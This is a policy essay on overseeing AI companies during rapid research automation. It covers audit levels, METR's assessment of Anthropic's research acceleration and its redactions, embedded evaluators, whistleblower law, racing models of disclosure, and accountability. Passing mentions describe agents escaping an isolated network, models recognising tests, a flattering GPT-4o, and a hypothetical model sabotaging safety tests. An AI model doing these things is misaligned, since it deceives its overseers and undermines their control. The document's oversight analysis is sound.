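In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced companies to move to AAL-2 soon and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

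Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A framework for an intelligence explosion would therefore begin with audits that mostly assume good faith, when a company might have more reason than ever to mislead. AAL-1 also examines only one system, while the evidence about automated research concerns the whole company. Auditors don't get records of how the company divides its compute until AAL-2, although these are among the most useful figures for spotting an explosion.

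Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can accurately describe what it examined and still give a wrong picture of the company. An auditor might find a public chatbot well controlled while a riskier internal model runs with wider permissions. Or the company might change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the tests, so that the system in use is no longer the one that was certified. They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically if one no longer holds.

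### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is a good test of how much an outsider can establish with a company's cooperation. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort equalled about two and a half full-time people. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys,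 code volumes, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR met frequently with the two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with it, and believed they knew more about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D than anyone else at the company.

METR's access resembles AAL-2 in breadth, although METR was measuring the speed of research, not testing whether Anthropic's safeguards work. It falls short of AAL-3, which lets an auditor examine anything that worries them. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the material too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

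METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

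METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps about 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

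Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. A researcher who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish. If Anthropic had published only the polls, the public would have had a number six times METR's estimate and no good way to discount it.

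### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one way of analysing the data. With other reasonable choices, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Which explanation is right matters because the estimate divides the recent rate of progress by the earlier rate, so missing some early progress would inflate it. For example, if Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true early rate was 13.5 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.4.

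Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration becomes visible only when analysts count internal models. METR also tests publicly available models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that testing them is becoming harder. If Wildeford is right, even excellent tests of public models could miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

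However, the internal scores came from Anthropic. METR also saw sample tasks and answers, which would help it notice a badly designed test. But to the extent that METR relied on the scores, it was taking Anthropic's word for them, and its estimate is only partly verified. The AAL-2 practice of repeating a sample of the company's tests is meant to address this problem.

Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two, though they still disagreed among themselves. They said it might be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. It might also be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

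METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of those limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter assessment might well have reached a different conclusion. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation of the results suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The published figures are much stronger evidence of a recent acceleration than of any such date, because they cover one year at one company and the analysis with the lowest result shows almost no change.

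METR had trouble keeping up with Anthropic's model development even during an eleven-week assessment. Anthropic finished training one model in August and September, while METR was working there, and another in September and October.

### Published conclusions, unpublished evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

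Anyone can read METR's conclusions, but METR acknowledged that its report does not let readers examine the evidence and decide whether those conclusions are right. The public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

METR said that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about which interpretation is best, as well as its honesty, and they cannot consult another expert who has seen the same evidence.

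Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said they keep competitors from learning how to speed up their research. Even if that justifies redacting the public version, someone other than METR could still read the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted version and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report. A second group of experts with access to the evidence could at least tell the public whether they agreed with METR.

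Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a description of how agents might misbehave is less useful to a competitor than an account of what speeds up research.

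The November assessment also has a gap that the redactions did not cause, because its scope no longer included a planned check of how much compute Anthropic uses for safety. Anthropic reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute it used for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research done by AI. These figures, which the company describes as conservative, are directly relevant to whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities, but they are still self-reported.

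### The public and private Risk Reports

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

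*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), describes a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the overall acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded two. Using the private numbers, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

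Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public report could not have told whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. The difference matters because Anthropic's own threshold for research automation is a doubled pace of progress. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it expected its estimate to err on the high side. That would justify saying the number was below two, but hardly justifies omitting how close it was or that the company might already have passed the threshold.

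METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

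A reviewer with only the public text could not have discovered the difference. This suggests that whenever a company publishes a safety report, an independent reader should compare it with the internal version and state whether the public one leaves the same impression. The comparison would take little work, and Anthropic set a precedent by sharing both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

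### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's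 permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

OpenAI had promised an equivalent arrangement but had not yet put it in place when METR's team began work at Anthropic. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, but its terms and legal weight are part of the separate question of what makes rules binding.

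The new terms give METR more freedom to publish than it had in the November assessment, which began earlier and which McCandlish described as separate. In that assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. With the embedded team, it can request redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic redacted the November report to avoid helping other developers, but CNA and UA.News do not list that reason among the new categories. How much more METR can publish will depend partly on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture".

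In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell calls the arrangement a real step but says six people cannot audit a frontier company. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns a security firm, calls the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

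Anthropic's own figures support Krell's worry. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, or 5,000 for each of the six METR evaluators. Automated monitoring sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The evaluators could reread all of those cases, but they would learn little about what the monitoring had missed. To find that out, they would have to sample the agents' work at random, including the great majority that the monitoring had not flagged.

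### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Inspectors at nuclear plants are an even closer parallel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require operators to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, which is nearly what Anthropic has offered METR. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, and the commission limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

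| | Basis for access | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear resident inspectors | Federal regulation | A government agency that recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry | Inspection reports, without sensitive security details |
| Resident examiners at US national banks | Federal law | A government agency funded mainly by charges on banks | Little of the routine findings; most formal enforcement orders |
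| METR's team at Anthropic | The company's agreement | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies equipment and access | METR's assessments, with limited redactions |

METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, which is that it is allowed to tell the public what it finds. Its major weakness is that it works at Anthropic by invitation. A nuclear operator cannot dismiss an inspector who writes an unwelcome report, and a bank cannot choose which agency examines it.

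A nuclear inspector can check a pump or a valve against the conditions of the plant's licence, and the reactor will be much the same next year. AI companies have no comparable licence and replace their most important systems within months, so an embedded evaluator has to decide what conduct is acceptable as well as whether the company meets that standard.

Legal access does not guarantee that inspectors notice trouble or act on it. Resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked at Wells Fargo, with the access and information that an AI evaluator would want, while the bank's employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised. The agency's 2017 review found that its supervisors had known by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives and had failed to follow them up properly.

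### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

METR depends on donations and does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an auditor softens a report to keep a paying client. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. An evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing access, and one whose reputation rests on seeing inside frontier companies would have little to do if those companies stopped inviting it.

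Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditors and companies. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An industry can fund its regulator without controlling it. Nuclear operators pay most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, but they cannot withhold the fee or hire a friendlier inspector. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, with an independent body choosing who audits whom.

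Control over access also affects what an evaluator can understand. METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers to collect data, analyze it and comment on METR's work. Their knowledge improved the assessment, but relying on them also meant that Anthropic's employees helped frame the questions. McCandlish says that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, and METR's criticism of the August report supports this. An evaluator that was less confident, or did not know what to ask for, might have accepted the explanations it was given.

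Publication rights determine whether the public sees a fair selection of results. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and three are critical. If the company can block publication, it could release only the seven favourable reviews, and everything published could still be accurate. Anthropic's lowest tier carries this risk because evaluators need permission to publish. A public register that listed every review from the day it started would at least show that three were missing.

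### Whistleblowers and the law

Employees already have access to the evidence and can report it without needing the company's approval for an assessment. For years AI companies' contracts made reporting difficult. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

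California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

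These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs and notices an unrecorded training run might not qualify, and a contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking, and a dangerous research programme may be legal.

The August Risk Report would be a hard case for a regulator. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who believed the report's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading could report it as a breach. The regulator would then have to decide whether a claim that may have been literally true had misled anyone about catastrophic risk, when METR considered that risk low.

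In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees, and under certain conditions it also protects people who go to the press. But it covers only breaches of the law, so it may not protect an employee who reveals something the company had no clear duty to report. Chan and colleagues find existing reporting duties inadequate or vague for companies' internal use of AI for research.

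US federal law also offers some protection through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. After a listing, an employee who reported that the company had misled investors about the pace of its research could be protected, though the law concerns investors' losses, not public danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would directly protect AI workers who report safety risks.

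Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the embedded team, which knows enough to understand their concerns. But SB 53 does not name private evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report, so those conversations are protected mainly by Anthropic's own policy. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would fix that, but it would not help with research that no employee sees. If AI runs an entire line of research, there may be nobody able to report a problem, and outsiders will have to rely on logs, monitoring and evaluators who know where to look.

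## When disclosure itself adds to the danger

Competitors, hackers and foreign governments also read what an AI company publishes, and some of them could use it in ways that make an intelligence explosion more dangerous. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for removing most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. The case against openness is that disclosure teaches rivals how to go faster, exposes security weaknesses, and intensifies a race by showing who is ahead. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a document can do any one of these things without the others.

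### How disclosure can do harm

The simplest claim is that disclosure teaches rivals. If a company finds a small experiment that reliably predicts the results of a full-size training run, a competitor that reads about it can skip months of work. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that once an algorithm is published, any number of people can use it at little extra cost. It also notes that ideas spread when staff and interns change employers. Secrecy therefore gives a company more time before rivals catch up, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

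Helping a rival catch up can also increase the number of actors taking risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model of competition between states, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But sharing can also encourage restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact even if no one enforces it.

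Anthropic says some information about its safety work could be useful to malicious actors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For example, a report on how AI agents escaped from an isolated network would show attackers a way in until the company fixed the flaw. Publishing the exact tests a company uses to catch misbehaving models could also spoil those tests, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

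Secrecy also creates security risks. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives the example of an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, and outside experts might have spotted it. The article also argues that when a company learns its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. They need much more detail than the public does, and publishing that detail could help someone build a weapon.

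It is harder to predict what happens when companies learn who is ahead. A company with a comfortable lead might slow down and take more care, while one that discovers a rival close behind might hurry. Researchers have used game theory to work out which effect is larger.

### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

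score = c − s

and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own (no information), teams that know only their own (private information), and teams that know everyone's (public information).

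With two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, each team has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

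When teams know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level in equilibrium equal to half its capability. Weak teams take the largest risks because they would probably lose if they were careful. The stronger of the two teams wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the overall risk is 1/3.

With public information, the leader's safety equals the size of its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 1.2, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. B would take that gamble because even a small chance of success is better for B than a victory for A. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, so that B could not overtake it even with no precautions, and this leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

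| Chance of disaster | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all possible pairs of teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| Teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Public information makes close races much more dangerous and lopsided races safer. In this example, close races are common enough that public information raises the average risk.

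The largest increase in risk, from 0% to 33%, happens when teams learn their own capability. No disclosure rule could prevent that, since AI companies test their own models constantly. A rule about what companies tell each other could affect only the smaller increase from 33% to 42%, and in other cases sharing lowers the risk. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk falls from 78% with private information to 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, and to keep their knowledge to themselves when enmity is higher or capability matters more. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

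Their model also has no regulator who could punish a team for neglecting safety. It therefore supports hiding capabilities from competitors in some circumstances, but gives no reason to hide them from an auditor or a government that keeps them confidential.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They keep the same trade-off between safety and performance, but give the first of two states a probability of winning equal to

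exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain, and the choices of the two states match those in the earlier model.

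Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at about m = 6. Below that, cutting safety adds so little to the chance of winning that two evenly matched states that know each other's capability have much less reason to do it. States that don't know each other's capability adjust more slowly as decisiveness falls, and a weak state that cuts safety now has some chance of winning. Knowing nothing, even about one's own capability, is still at least as safe as private information.

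Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about their production. The United States hurried to catch up, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, instead intensified competition by revealing that the Soviet Union, which the United States had underestimated, was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into building their own.

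These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common, because they were chosen to illustrate the theory. The missile case was also partly a contest over how many weapons each side built, rather than a race to invent something first.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and they suggest that states believe it is high when those states expect rapid progress or feel certain about the technical details. AI companies that improve successive models by known methods fit that description fairly well. An intelligence explosion could raise m further if a small lead compounds, because the leading company would use its better models to build still better ones. That would strengthen the case for hiding who is ahead, while the public's need to know would also become more urgent.

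The later model also covers races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its caution but gets only part of the benefit. AI companies are already in this position, since a system under internal testing can do harm whether or not its developer takes the lead. A leading company therefore has a selfish reason to share safety techniques with the companies behind it.

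### Openness about methods, safety, capabilities and goals

Bostrom considers separately the things a developer could be open about. He thinks openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals is plausibly good, both for people alive now and for future generations. Openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition in the final stages of a race.

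His main worry is that a close race would remove the option of pausing. Suppose a developer has an AI system ready except for its controls, which need six more months to build and test. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months, but one whose rivals have the same algorithms would be overtaken by somebody less careful. A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it without falling behind.

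Bostrom takes the argument for openness seriously. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Some people also hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw.

Bostrom calls his analysis preliminary, and the industry has changed since he wrote it. At the time, researchers at the leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Their research is now largely closed, so the practical question is which parts to open. His distinctions suggest starting with goals. A company could publish the conditions under which it would pause or would let AI choose research directions without telling a competitor how to train a better model.

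### The defence of Anthropic's redactions

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and a co-founder, defended the redactions on the day METR published its assessment. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the company's speed-up would be commercially damaging and might hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

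His safety argument is that disclosure could teach rivals, and this is credible for at least some of the material. Thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A competitor would like to know which obstacles Anthropic met and how it overcame them. But a member of the public who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue needs the same analysis. METR could publish its conclusion about bottlenecks, but not the evidence that would let another expert challenge it.

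The redactions do much less to reduce the danger of revealing who is ahead. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, which could make a competitor hurry. The finding does not show how far ahead Anthropic is, so it is less provocative than the public information in the racing models. On balance, publishing it was surely right, because otherwise the public would not know that an independent group had found a large acceleration.

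McCandlish's two reasons are hard for outsiders to separate. A company would want to hide a profitable training method even if publishing it posed no danger, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that month. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. This doesn't show that the safety reason was insincere, but it does suggest that somebody else should check it. A company could label each redaction as made for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both, and an expert who had read the full text could say whether the label was fair.

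When METR presented the assessment, it said that the redactions require the public to rely heavily on its judgement. McCandlish accepts that outsiders will find the work harder to check. His concern about helping competitors justifies keeping the evidence out of a public document, but it doesn't justify showing it to only one assessor, since the same confidentiality rules could bind a second. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but two independent groups would be less likely to make the same mistake.

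### Who could see what

These arguments point towards tiered disclosure, in which each audience gets only the information it needs. Anthropic already does this to some extent. Infobae describes Anthropic's approach as giving evaluators deep access in exchange for evidence and reasoned conclusions that they can share. The table below extends the idea to other audiences. Rival developers and foreign states can read anything the public can, so their columns list only the additional information they would receive.

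| Information | Public | Auditors | Government | Rival developers | Foreign states | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | A summary at once, with technical details after a fix | Full records | A full report at once | Early warning of weaknesses they may share | Warning of harm that could cross borders | Others can prevent a repeat, but attackers could use an open weakness |
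| Automation levels | Overall share and trend | Figures for each task, with the records behind them | Figures for each type of task, with fully AI-led research flagged | Nothing more | Nothing more, unless an agreement requires it | The figures reveal the pace of automation without explaining how to match it |
| Training methods | Conclusions about risk | Whatever affects the risk, read on company premises | Access for a specific investigation | Safety techniques only | Nothing more | A rival can copy a method as soon as it understands it |
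| Model weights | Nothing, unless a safety assessment supports release | Use of the model on secure machines, without a copy | The same as auditors | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nobody can recall a copy |

Incident reports go to the widest audience because they usually become less dangerous to publish over time. Once engineers have closed a security hole, describing it helps defenders more than attackers. If other companies might have the same weakness, warning them privately before publishing the report gives them time to fix it.

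It is harder to decide whether automation levels should be public or confidential. The public needs some measure of how close a company is to handing its research over to AI, but exact figures might help rivals judge who is narrowly ahead. Companies could publish broad ranges, such as 20% to 40% of tasks, and give officials the exact numbers. The benefit of using ranges is uncertain, because two companies in the same range would still know they were fairly close, and neither racing model covers this kind of partial information.

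Auditors would see more about training methods than METR's embedded team does now. CNA reports that model architecture remains off limits to the team. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If an auditor suspects that a design makes a model harder to monitor, a general ban on discussing architecture would prevent her from checking.

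Model weights need the strictest protection, because anyone who holds them can run and modify the model without the developer's safeguards. Some developers still publish their weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when they should, and proposes basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under that rule, a company could publish the weights of a weak model and withhold those of one that could do AI research on its own.

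### Disputes that tiers leave open

Under tiered disclosure, trade secrecy no longer justifies keeping evidence from everyone. A company can withhold a training method from the public and competitors while still letting an auditor bound by confidentiality examine it. Tiers also remove much of the conflict over incident reports, which is often about timing.

Bostrom's categories do not settle what counts as a safety technique. Suppose a company invents a better way to monitor AI agents. Sharing it would make other companies' agents safer, but it might also let those companies trust their agents with longer tasks and so speed up their research. Under Bostrom's categories, the first effect is a reason to share the method and the second is a reason to withhold it, so somebody would have to decide which matters more in each case.

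Every additional reader also creates another chance of a leak. A government that received task-by-task figures from every company would know more about the race than anyone else, and foreign spies would want those figures. Officials might also be tempted to pass one company's methods to another they favoured. Keeping the most sensitive material on the company's own machines, where officials can read it but not take it away, reduces the danger of theft, but officials could still pass on what they remember.

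The most difficult dispute is about power, because the tiers that keep methods and weights away from careless rivals also protect the leader's advantage. If the tiers worked perfectly during an intelligence explosion, one company could pull far ahead while complying with the rules. Bostrom's analysis suggests that such a lead would give the company time to be careful, but also make it more likely that a small group ended up controlling the technology.

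## Who answers for decisions when AI systems do and review the research

A named person can answer for a decision if they made or approved it, understood it well enough to explain it, and could have decided otherwise. An auditor will eventually want to ask such a person why the company acted as it did, and Bovens's definition of accountability assumes that the person exists. When AI agents run the experiments and other agents check the results, a company can still name a person for every decision, but that person may be unable to explain it and may never have had a real chance to refuse.

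### Answerability, sign-off and liability

A person can formally sign off on a decision without being able to judge the reasons for it. Suppose an AI agent recommends a $500 million training run and attaches a 200-page analysis that other agents have checked. A research director has one afternoon to decide, so she reads the two-page summary, sees nothing wrong and approves the run. If the new model later sabotages safety tests, she can repeat the summary's reasons but can't say whether they justified the run.

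Legal liability can exist without any such person. An article in the National Law Review points out that a trading firm cannot escape liability for a malfunctioning algorithm by blaming the software. The people who lost money may get compensation, but a regulator won't learn from the payment what went wrong or whether the next system has the same fault.

American criminal courts already face a simple version of the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the tool, but required written warnings about its limitations and barred them from letting the score determine a sentence. The judge is named and free to disregard the score, but trade secrecy prevents her from examining how the tool reached it, so she can answer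 only for how much weight she gave it. If the owner disclosed the method, anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS, but a research director might receive every document behind an AI agent's proposal and still be unable to judge it.

### The responsibility gap

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. In his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this doesn't always hold for a machine that continues to learn in use, because it may behave in ways that nobody programmed or could have foreseen. He concluded that no one has enough control over some of its actions to deserve the blame for them.

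The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology becomes. The National Law Review article applies the same idea to companies, saying they can delegate work to an AI system but not responsibility for what it does. AI companies could hardly deny that they chose to delegate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

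This reply deals well with blame but less well with explanation. A director who lets an agent choose its own experiments can explain why she trusted it, what limits she set and how she checked on it, but she may have no idea why it chose one experiment over another. If a regulator mainly needs to know whether the delegation was reasonable, her explanation may be enough. The reply fails if nobody decided to delegate. A hundred teams might each let their agents skip one approval step over a year, leaving the company with a largely automated research process that no one had approved as a whole.

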